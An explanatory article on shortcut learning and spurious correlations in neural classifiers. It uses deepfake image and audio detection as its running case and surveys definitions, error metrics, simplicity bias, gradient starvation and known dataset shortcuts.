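# Shortcut Learning and Spurious Correlations in Classifiers, with Deepfake Detection as the Case

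## What a shortcut is, and when a cue counts as spurious

Shortcut learning happens when a program that learns from examples comes to rely on an incidental property of those examples. Its answers are right only while that property holds. The standard illustration is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed to visitors in a Berlin courtyard in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed to add fractions, read words, spell and know the calendar, and he did much of this for strangers as well as for his master. In September 1904 a commission that included a circus manager looked for the signals that horse trainers use and found none.

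*Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reports the tests he ran in October and November 1904 that explained the horse's answers. Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody present did. For sums, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums with the total known. Pfungst then tested Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

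The signal was a head movement. After asking a question, people bent forward a little to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst tested this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the 14th tap, and Hans stopped there.

The questioner normally knew the answer and stood in plain view, so a thousand more questions asked the same way would have brought nearly as many correct answers. Exposing this took an intervention, which meant changing one condition, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the answers changed. Interventions can also go wrong. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. He got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which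 made it look as if the horse did not need to see.

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the same problem in machine learning, starts from the horse and declares modern models "no different".

### Training and testing on one source

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. Developers collect labelled examples and use a procedure to adjust the many numbers in a function until its average error on those examples is small, rather than writing the rule themselves. Any property of the input that helps to predict the label can serve as a cue, and the trained function tends to rely on the easy ones. The labels give the right answer but not the reason for it. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that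 developers have limited control over which one the procedure finds.

To test a classifier, developers usually shuffle the collection before training and hold part of it back. Because the split is random, both parts have the same make-up. Statisticians call the held-back part an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set, or more plainly, a same-source test. Such a test can reveal that a classifier has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on an accident of the collection, because the accident is in both parts. Suppose 97% of the cow photographs show grass and 97% of the camel photographs show sand. A rule based only on the ground scores 97% on the training photographs and about 97% on the held-back ones. A bigger test set would measure that score more precisely but would not reveal that the rule ignores the animals.

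*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by sorting decision rules according to which data they work on. Most conceivable rules do not fit the training data. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on test data from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on out-of-distribution data, in which the link between cue and label has changed. The intended rule works on all three.

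Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. It could also have learned to count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures with the original layout and sizes could not have distinguished either rule from one based on shape. A shifted test must change the cue the network uses. For example, varying the size of the shapes defeats a pixel-counting rule but doesn't affect a position rule.

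The definition's usefulness therefore depends on the shifted test. Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should contain a clear shift, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard for most current models. The last requirement makes sense for a public benchmark, but someone checking a single classifier has no reason to skip a test because other classifiers pass it.

### Two classes from two places

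Deepfake detection classifies items as real or fake. A camera or microphone recorded the real items, and a model generated or manipulated the fake ones. Audio researchers call the two labels "bona fide" and "spoof". The program that produced a fake is its generator, and a detector is meant to find generation traces, the patterns that the generator leaves in the signal.

Real and fake material rarely has a common origin, whereas photographs of cows and camels can come from the same photographers. A developer typically takes the real photographs from an archive or a website and makes the fakes by running a few generators, so the two sets differ in file format, image size, compression and subject. Each of these differences is a confound, meaning that it comes from how somebody collected or processed the data and not from what the label means. In causal inference, the word has a narrower use: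 a confounder is a common cause of two things. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, complain that machine-learning papers apply the word loosely to the cue itself. In a dataset of real and fake images, the common cause is a file's source, which determines both its label and its format.

Confounds in speech are harder to notice. Text-to-speech systems often speak in one characteristic voice, and *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) argues that a detector can learn to recognise that voice instead of the signs of synthesis. Silence may be another confound. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) measured real and fake speech in ASVspoof, a series of public challenges with their own data sets. In the 2019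 edition, the length of the silence before the first word was one of the strongest differences between the classes. The difference was smaller in the 2021 edition because preparing the data had removed the opening silence from the real recordings. Since this change had nothing to do with the fakes, the length of the silence is not a true mark of synthetic speech.

### Defining a spurious cue by cause or by purpose

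A definition through failed tests does not explain why a rule fails. Rubio and colleagues try to supply the reason with a causal graph of how a speech collection comes about. At the top stands the mechanism that produced the sound, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. The mechanism fixes the true label. A synthesis system also leaves two kinds of mark in the recording:

- intrinsic artifacts, written Z, which come with synthesis however anyone implements it, such as phase anomalies from the component that produces the final sound wave;
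- pipeline choices, written C<sub>d</sub>, such as unnatural pauses or a habit of scaling every file to the same peak loudness.

Telephone codecs and other channel effects can also alter a recording, but they do not depend on the mechanism.

A classifier has a "confounded shortcut dependency" if two conditions hold. First, the pipeline choices must correlate with the label in the training data. Second, the classifier's internal representation must carry information about C<sub>d</sub> beyond what Z accounts for; that is, the representation and C<sub>d</sub> must be dependent given Z. The first condition concerns the data and the second concerns the classifier, so an audit that only computes statistics on a collection can show that a spurious correlation exists, but not that a particular classifier uses it.

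The graph also separates shortcuts from domain shift, a change in the conditions of recording or transmission. A detector that does badly on telephone calls may have learned the right traces, which the codec then removed. The test of Geirhos and colleagues cannot by itself distinguish that detector from one that relied on the length of the silence. Rubio and colleagues therefore treat failure on new data as a symptom of a shortcut, not its definition.

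Their distinction between Z and C<sub>d</sub> is less causal than the notation suggests. They acknowledge that the synthesis system produces both. Intrinsic artifacts differ only in that one expects them from every implementation, which is a claim about stability. A correlation can be stable even when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so a statistician calls their correlation spurious, yet it will still be there next year and one could predict tides from it fairly well. Bell and Wang also cite a looser criterion from Arjovsky and colleagues, under which a correlation is spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The looser criterion matters more to someone building a classifier, and a causal account is useful because it gives reasons to expect that a correlation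 will or won't hold.

Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation between an input feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task as its owner intends it. A model that bases its decisions on such a feature has taken a shortcut. Their example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. If the owner wants it to judge by the bird, the water in the background is a spurious cue, but if the owner wants it to judge by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds do spend their time near water, so a cue can be spurious under this definition even if it would keep working for years. Other correlations come from how the data was sampled, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

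Bell and Wang examined 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed to generalise, because a human would not use it, or because it did harm. What a human would use is a poor guide for detecting fakes, because a detector is most useful where people see and hear nothing wrong.

A cue can correlate perfectly with the label and still be spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, exclude this case by calling an attribute spurious only when it does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object to this definition, and deepfake collections support their objection. If every real image is a JPEG file and every fake is a PNG file, the format predicts the label without error, so the definition does not count this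 severe confound as spurious.

### Three cues in a fake-image detector

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cues. Many image generators compute a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to full size, and this upsampling can leave a faint regular pattern. On the causal definition, the pattern is a legitimate cue because generating the image produced it. On shifted tests, the results are mixed. A detector that looks for the pattern may do well on new subjects from the same generator but fail on a generator that enlarges differently, or on images smoothed by heavy compression. Whether the cue is useful also depends on the detector's purpose. A real photograph sharpened with an upscaling model may carry a similar pattern, and flagging it would help a user who wants to know whether a model altered the pixels, but not one who wants to know whether the event happened.

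File format is the easiest cue to classify as spurious. Saving a photograph as a PNG does not make it fake, the correlation between format and label disappears once a website converts all uploads to one format, and hardly anyone wants a detector that relies on the format. Some generators write PNG by default, so generating an image does in a sense cause its format, but on the graph of Rubio and colleagues this is a pipeline choice that a different save setting would undo.

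A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that a generator adds to its output to show where it came from. The definitions disagree most about this cue. The link between the mark and generated images is causal, because the generator put the mark there, and Steinmann and colleagues list watermarking among the correlations that people induce deliberately and for benign reasons. But the link breaks easily. Cropping can remove a visible mark, anyone can paste one onto a real photograph, and a generator need not add one at all, so a detector that depends on the mark will fail a shifted test. Whether the mark counts as spurious depends on the user. A company that wants to know whether its own generator made an image has good reason to look for the mark, preferably with a decoder built for the job. A newsroom with an unmarked picture needs a detector that works without the mark, because a classifier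 that has learned to treat unmarked images as real could mislead it.

Some of these disagreements are only about words. If a detector fails on a new generator because the upsampling pattern has changed, the sensible response is to train on more generators, whether one calls the old pattern a shortcut or the failure a domain shift. The distinction matters when compression may be the cause. If compression hides a genuine trace, training on compressed copies of both classes may help. But if the detector was using compression itself to tell the classes apart, more files with the same imbalance will not help, and someone has to remove the correlation between compression and label. For watermarks, the owner has to decide before training what the detector is for, because no measurement on the data can determine that.

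In a workable definition, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the collected data but not reliably where the classifier will be used, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link. The idea of stability comes from the causal account, but the user chooses the setting, so whoever builds or buys a detector must say where it will be used. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely do so, and that requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make every correlation spurious, because one can always imagine data that break it.

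### Error rates, and what an average hides

A detector usually scores how likely each item is to be fake and labels it fake if the score is above a threshold. The invented counts below are for a detector that relies heavily on a watermark.

| Group | Items | Called fake | Called real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, with watermark | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Fake, no watermark | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
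| Real, no watermark | 950 | 19 | 931 | 98% |
| Real, with watermark | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

A false positive is a real item that the detector labels fake. The detector makes 19 + 40 = 59 of these errors on 1,000 real items, a false positive rate of 5.9%. A false negative is a fake item that it labels real. It makes 9 + 70 = 79 of these errors on 1,000 fakes, a false negative rate of 7.9%. Overall accuracy is 93.1%.

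Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, and guessing would achieve 50%. The counts in this example come from a single threshold, so they only narrow the EER to between 5.9% and 7.9%. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random fake gets a higher fake score than a random real item, and chance is again 50%. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real items score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four fake-real pairs, so the AUC is 75%. A good AUC or EER on new material does not show whether the threshold chosen on the old material still suits it.

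All of these are averages over the mixture of items in the test set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue, here the 20% for real images with a watermark. Ye and colleagues draw the same contrast for training, where the ordinary objective is to minimise the expected loss over all groups, weighted by how common they are, while the worst-group loss is the maximum over groups. In ordinary training, the 900 marked fakes therefore count nine times as much as the 100 unmarked ones. To compute worst-group accuracy, the tester must already suspect the cue and have items in every group. If every fake carries the cue and no real item does, two of the four groups are empty, and the tester has to make the missing items, for example by removing the mark from some fakes and adding it to some photographs.

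Now suppose the same detector is used on a website that strips watermarks from all images but changes nothing else about them. Every fake is then in the group with 30% accuracy, and every real image is in the group with 98%. The false positive rate falls from 5.9% to 2%, but the false negative rate rises from 7.9% to 70%. Accuracy on equal numbers of real and fake images drops from 93% to 64%.

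## Why training settles on the easiest cue

In some datasets, the most accurate possible rule is itself a shortcut, so even a perfect learner would use it. Suppose a detector classifies clips as real or fake using two cues (the numbers are invented). A watermark appears on 95% of the fakes and 1% of the real clips. A test for generation traces is positive for 80% of the fakes and, wrongly, for 20% of the real clips. The two classes are equally common. Within each class the cues are independent, so fakes with a watermark test positive as often as fakes without one.

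The best rule adds up the evidence from both cues. For each reading, divide its frequency among fakes by its frequency among real clips and take the natural logarithm. The result is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the reading points to a fake:

- watermark present: ln(0.95/0.01) = +4.55
- watermark absent: ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99
- trace found: ln(0.80/0.20) = +1.39
- no trace found: ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39

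Because the classes are equally common and the cues independent within each class, a clip is more likely to be fake than real exactly when the sum is positive. The four possible sums, rounded after adding, are:

| | Trace found | No trace found |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | +5.94 | +3.17 |
| No watermark | −1.60 | −4.37 |

The mark always decides the label, because the trace moves the score but never changes its sign. This rule is right on 95% of fakes and 99% of real clips, or 97% overall, while a rule based on the trace alone gets 80%. But if somebody strips the marks, every fake passes, and if somebody stamps the mark on real clips, the detector flags all of them. The trace-only rule would still get 80% in both cases. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regularised linear regression, where relying on the spurious part of the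 input can lower the error on same-source data.

The optimal rule still uses the trace. Once the marks are gone, every clip scores either −1.60 or −4.37 depending on the trace, so moving the threshold from 0 to −3 would bring accuracy back to 80%. Moving the threshold would not help a network that never learned the trace.

Making the mark rarer among fakes changes the best rule only when the drop is large. If a share q of the fakes carries the mark, an unmarked clip with a trace scores ln((1−q)/0.99) + 1.39, which is positive only when q is below about 75%. At 70%, the best rule flags any clip that has either the mark or the trace. Its accuracy is 87% on same-source data and 80% after somebody strips the marks. It would still flag every real clip with a forged mark, because a mark without a trace indicates a fake until fewer than 4% of fakes carry the mark. Collecting unmarked fakes therefore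 protects against stripping long before it protects against forgery. Protecting against forgery requires marked real clips as well.

In this example the trace is unreliable, so the mark provides information that no other cue does. But networks also take shortcuts when a legitimate cue predicts the label perfectly and the best rule would not need the shortcut. The reason lies in how networks are trained.

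### What makes a cue easy

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each input is a list of numbers and each number is a separate cue. They measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of cuts along the number line that gets the best accuracy from it, so fewer cuts mean a simpler cue. For the simplest cue, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so one cut separates them. For a harder cue, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, which take four or six cuts to separate.

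Shah and colleagues tested which cues a trained network used by replacing one cue's values with values drawn at random from other examples, which breaks the cue's link with the label. Scrambling the one-cut cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others did not change it, even when there were 249 harder cues that each predicted the label perfectly. The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the harder cues, because networks of the same kind reached 100% accuracy on them when Shah and colleagues removed the one-cut cue.

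In another test, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time and each seven-band cue was always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on same-source data. The worked example does not explain this result, because here the shortcut lowers accuracy even on same-source data.

The same pattern appeared in images that stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, relied on the digit, not the vehicle, even though GoogLeNet could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

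Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one single-cut cue, one three-band cue and random noise. With d inputs, the weight on the single-cut cue ends up roughly √d times the weight on the three-band cue. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general definition and proof, also for one hidden layer. In addition to their results, Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious cues in real data are usually the simple ones. This is plausible for a file format or a logo, but counting cuts cannot show which of two single-cut cues is simpler.

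Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, can compare such cues because they separate two properties. Predictivity is how often a cue points to the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. Their artificial inputs have the form

x = α<sub>s</sub>z<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>z<sub>c</sub>w<sub>c</sub>,

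where z<sub>s</sub> and z<sub>c</sub> are the values of the shortcut and the intended ("core") cue, w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>c</sub> are random directions, and the factors α set how strongly each cue shows in the input. Raising α makes a cue more available without making it more accurate. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the reliance of the best possible classifier, so the measure does not blame a network for using a cue that the data justify.

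When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. If the shortcut's signal was sufficiently stronger, they relied on it more than on the core cue even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Such a network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ, where α is the strength of the cue's signal and μ rises with its predictivity. For cues that are 85% and 90% predictive, μ is 1.04 and 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once its signal is about 24% stronger. The derivation approximates the network and gives the direction of the bias, not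 its size in practice.

In photographs, a cue's availability depends partly on how much of the image it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on the Waterbirds collection, which shows landbirds and waterbirds against land or water. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour raised this accuracy. By this definition, a bright logo should be more available than a faint upsampling pattern, but the experiments did not include deepfake detectors.

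*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) complicates the separation between availability and predictivity. It connects shortcuts to the patterns that a linear network learns first, and its measure of availability rose with the correlation between shortcut and label. The measure also missed a shortcut in Waterbirds that the network learned later than another one. Designers of artificial data can set availability and predictivity independently, but someone who measures availability in an ordinary dataset may be measuring some predictivity too.

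### How one cue crowds out another

Most classifiers train by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. Write y = +1 for a fake, y = −1 for a real item and f(x) for the classifier's score. The loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y f(x))).

The product y f(x) is the example's margin, which is positive if the score is on the correct side and grows with confidence. Each training step changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and each example's pull on the score is 1/(1 + exp(margin)). An example with a margin of 0 has a pull of 1/2. Once the network in the worked example has learned the mark, it scores a marked fake at +4.55, and that fake's pull is 1/96.

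The training signal for the other cues then weakens. If a network has learned only the mark, and scores clips at +4.55 and −2.99, the average pull over all clips has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06. The push towards learning the trace is about one ninth as strong as at the start, and most of what remains comes from the unmarked clips.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They described it for a frequent cue that slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to cues of different strength. They studied networks so wide that the output is approximately a linear function of the weights, and split what such a network can learn into separate features. Feature i has strength s<sub>i</sub>, and z<sub>j</sub>* is the trained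 network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz<sub>j</sub>*/d(s<sub>i</sub>²) < 0,

that is, if making i stronger leaves the network less responsive to j at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength occur together in the same examples with a small overlap.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate gradient starvation with points in two crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. They also note that starvation, the neglect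 of weaker cues, may prevent overfitting if the dominant cue is as good on new data as on old.

A classifier can also come to rely on a spurious cue simply because the cue agrees with the label in most training examples. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) isolated this effect in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* with a simple task that has two inputs. One input equals the label, so it predicts perfectly. The other is +B or −B, and its sign matches the label with probability p. The straight boundary with the widest gap between the classes ignores the second input, and gradient descent would reach that boundary if it ran forever. But the first step changes the weight on the spurious input in proportion to (2p−1)B. With p = 0.95 and B = 1, that change is 0.9, compared with 1 for the perfect input. Gradients shrink as the margins grow, so later steps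 correct the mistake very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the relative contribution of the spurious input shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, it takes about a million steps to halve the contribution that remains after a thousand. They call this failure a statistical skew.

To test the idea in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of every image in a dataset, one with an added colour cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new points and doesn't change the widest possible gap between the classes, yet networks trained on the copied set relied more on the colour, both for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. Duplicates in a training set can therefore make a network rely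 more on a shortcut.

### Why longer training does not remove the shortcut

Even enough training to correct slow errors may not solve the problem, because two further results show that the solution training approaches can depend on the shortcut. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy brings the direction of the weights closer to that of the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest weights, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

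Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more images, probably because a larger collection includes harder cases. A classifier can fit the majority of examples, where the spurious cue agrees with the label, by putting one moderate weight on the cue, and use the legitimate features to fit only the small minority. This takes less total weight than fitting every example with the legitimate features. The researchers call the difference a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone divided by the size needed to fit all examples, using legitimate features in both cases. If the cue takes the values ±1, its weight in the max-margin classifier is at least 1 − 2√r. When r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so flipping a cue that agrees with the label lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example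 whose margin was 1.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, make the case against the training objective most directly. Their inputs are

x = [Bz, y, δ].

The first entry of each input is a shortcut z that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, multiplied by B = 10. The second entry is the label itself, and the other 298, δ, are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10<sup>−9</sup>. On test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the classifier was right less than 40% of the time, even though the second entry still gave the label.

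The classifier again relies on the shortcut because it needs smaller weights. The shortcut is ten times larger than the perfect cue, so a tenth of the weight has the same effect on the score. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, and the classifier fits these by memorising their noise. When the noise has many entries, memorising it raises the margins of those examples a lot and changes the others little. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue if the shortcut gets few examples wrong, the noise has enough entries and the shortcut's scale, B, is large enough. They also proved that, with fewer input features than examples, a classifier that gives every example the same margin must ignore both the shortcut and the noise.

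Puli and colleagues use the result to criticise earlier accounts. They argue that simplicity bias describes the start of training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive cue later. In their data, both cues are equally simple by Shah's definition. The data also violate an assumption in the proof of gradient starvation, yet the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed still helps. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the penalty making margins more even.

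Puli's result appears to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' proof that availability does not bias linear networks. Noise probably explains the difference. Hermann's inputs contain only two cues, so a classifier has nothing with which to memorise exceptions, while Puli's have hundreds of noise entries. Photographs and recordings effectively do too, so the exemption of linear models is a poor guide to practice.

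Memorisation also explains why larger networks can do worse on rare groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models trained on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. They gave rare groups, such as blond men, extra weight in the loss so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. That error rose above 60% in networks large enough to fit every training example, while the average error fell. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best large model had 42.4%.

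Under this weighting, a small model has to find a cue that also works for the exceptions because it cannot memorise them, whereas a large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the rest. In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large and the spurious cue was clear compared with the legitimate one. With balanced groups, they did better. Model size is not the cause of shortcuts in general, because Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error in models of every size without this weighting, and Puli's classifier learns a shortcut despite having fewer parameters than training examples.

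These proofs all cover linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer, or very wide networks that behave almost linearly. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental, and most of it comes from small images with an added cue or from a few standard datasets such as Waterbirds. The experiments consistently show that networks rely on easy cues more than the data justify, but they rarely show which mechanism is responsible, because several usually operate at once. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains failure even in the simplest tasks.

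### Other optimisers and architectures

More recent work examines how far this tendency depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient on small random batches. Adam, a common default, also adjusts the step size for each weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared the two on MNIST digits with a small red or green patch whose colour matched the class. When the patch colours were swapped at test time, a two-layer network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and one trained with Adam got 86%. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear classifier more often (95.5% against 84%), which fits the idea that SGD finds simpler rules.

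SGD sometimes does better than an optimiser that learns patterns more evenly. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the update across the directions of a weight matrix. In linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then the weaker ones, while a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same speed. They then trained a small convolutional network on digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the class. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant cue, and SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant cue and Muon did better. Learning the strongest cue first is therefore harmful only if that cue is spurious, which someone building a detector usually does not know in advance.

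Learning rate, the size of each training step, has given contradictory results. Puli and colleagues changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points by tuning learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the better combination included a larger learning rate. Suhail and Sethi found in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) that higher learning rates increased reliance on the shortcut. The results may differ because Suhail and Sethi's shortcut, a white patch in a different place for each class, predicted the label perfectly. In CelebA, some training examples contradict the shortcut, and keeping their margins close to those of the other examples makes a network rely on it less. When no examples contradict the shortcut, a rule based on the patch alone can give every example the same margin.

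Suhail and Sethi also compared three architectures on four collections of small pictures. On images without the patch, accuracy fell most in vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and relate every tile to every other, and least in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Fully connected networks came between. The patch's position indicated the class, and a convolutional filter treats all positions alike, so the test may have favoured convolutional networks. A follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), added a cue based on brightness. Transformers without any encoding of position almost entirely ignored the actual content of the images, so position cannot be the whole explanation. Convolutional networks relied least on shortcuts at low learning rates.

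Convolutional networks can still rely on shortcuts despite these comparisons. Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied completely on the simple cue. Results from small pictures with a planted patch are also a weak basis for choosing a deepfake detector's architecture, because the detector may start from a pretrained model and has to cope with cues, such as compression, that cover the whole image.

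### Faulty data or faulty training

The mechanisms support two explanations for shortcut learning. The first is that the training data contains a correlation that should not be there, and training works as intended when it exploits that correlation. The second is that the data contains enough information to find the right rule, but the training procedure picks a worse one.

Puli and colleagues argue for the second diagnosis where a legitimate cue determines the label, as hair colour does in CelebA. Sagawa's results with large models support this. Weighting the groups equally removes the correlation between background and bird from the objective, so a perfect learner with unlimited data would ignore the background, but the large models still used it. In deepfake detection, the right diagnosis depends on how reliable the trace is. If the trace survives in every file, the second diagnosis applies.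 If compression often erases it, the task is more like the watermark example, where a training procedure that came closer to the optimum would also rely more on the watermark.

A developer who suspects a particular cue can check which case applies by removing it from both classes and training again, as Shah and colleagues did with their simple cue. If accuracy on held-back data stays near 100%, the data contained the legitimate information and the original training failed to use it. If accuracy drops to 80%, the shortcut accounted for the difference, though a poor training procedure could also have caused some of the drop.

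Under the first diagnosis, the remedy is to change the data. If the watermark is equally common among fakes and real clips, its log-likelihood ratio is zero and the best rule uses only the trace. The same change removes the first push towards the spurious cue in Nagarajan's analysis and the harm from model size in Sagawa's simulations, so it helps under either diagnosis. Balancing the data by giving rare examples more weight leads a linear classifier to the same max-margin solution, but balancing it by discarding majority examples can change that solution. Sagawa and colleagues found that large models did much better on the worst group with discarding than with weighting, though discarding leaves less data to learn from.

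Balancing also covers only the cues that someone has identified. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can perform worse on one group than another, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are harder to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs on mostly bluish pictures, with a few greenish ones. The tint was not correlated with the label, but accuracy fell by at least 20% when they made all the test pictures greenish.

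The second diagnosis leads to changes in the loss, the optimiser or the size of the model, and some of these work without anyone specifying the cue. Puli and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.5% to between 70% and 77% by discouraging large margins, without using any gender labels. But no such method can help if every fake has the mark and no real clip does, because nothing in the data then favours the trace over the mark. Someone has to add examples that break the link between the mark and the label, or specify which cue to ignore.

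Either repair can lower a detector's score on the old test. In the watermark example, a detector that switches from the mark to the trace drops from 97% to 80% on same-source data, so a team that chooses between detectors by that score will keep the one that uses the shortcut.

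## Known shortcuts in image and audio classifiers

Researchers planted most of the cues in the experiments described so far. The cases in this section come mainly from datasets built for ordinary purposes, where the cue got in by accident. How a cue got in is a good guide to where to look for cues in other data.

### Marks on the image

Researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, to compare programs that recognise 20 kinds of object, including horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that scored well on it using Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of an image. Heat maps of the pixels behind the classifier's decisions highlighted the lower left corner of some horse pictures, where there was a source tag. The pictures came from the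 photo-sharing site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark.

Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. But only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so the classifier must have recognised many of the others differently. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps and found that some decisions relied on a horse with its rider, and others on wooden hurdles and similar riding equipment. A classifier can therefore use a shortcut for some items and a reasonable rule for others, and its accuracy on a class doesn't show how many items it handles each way.

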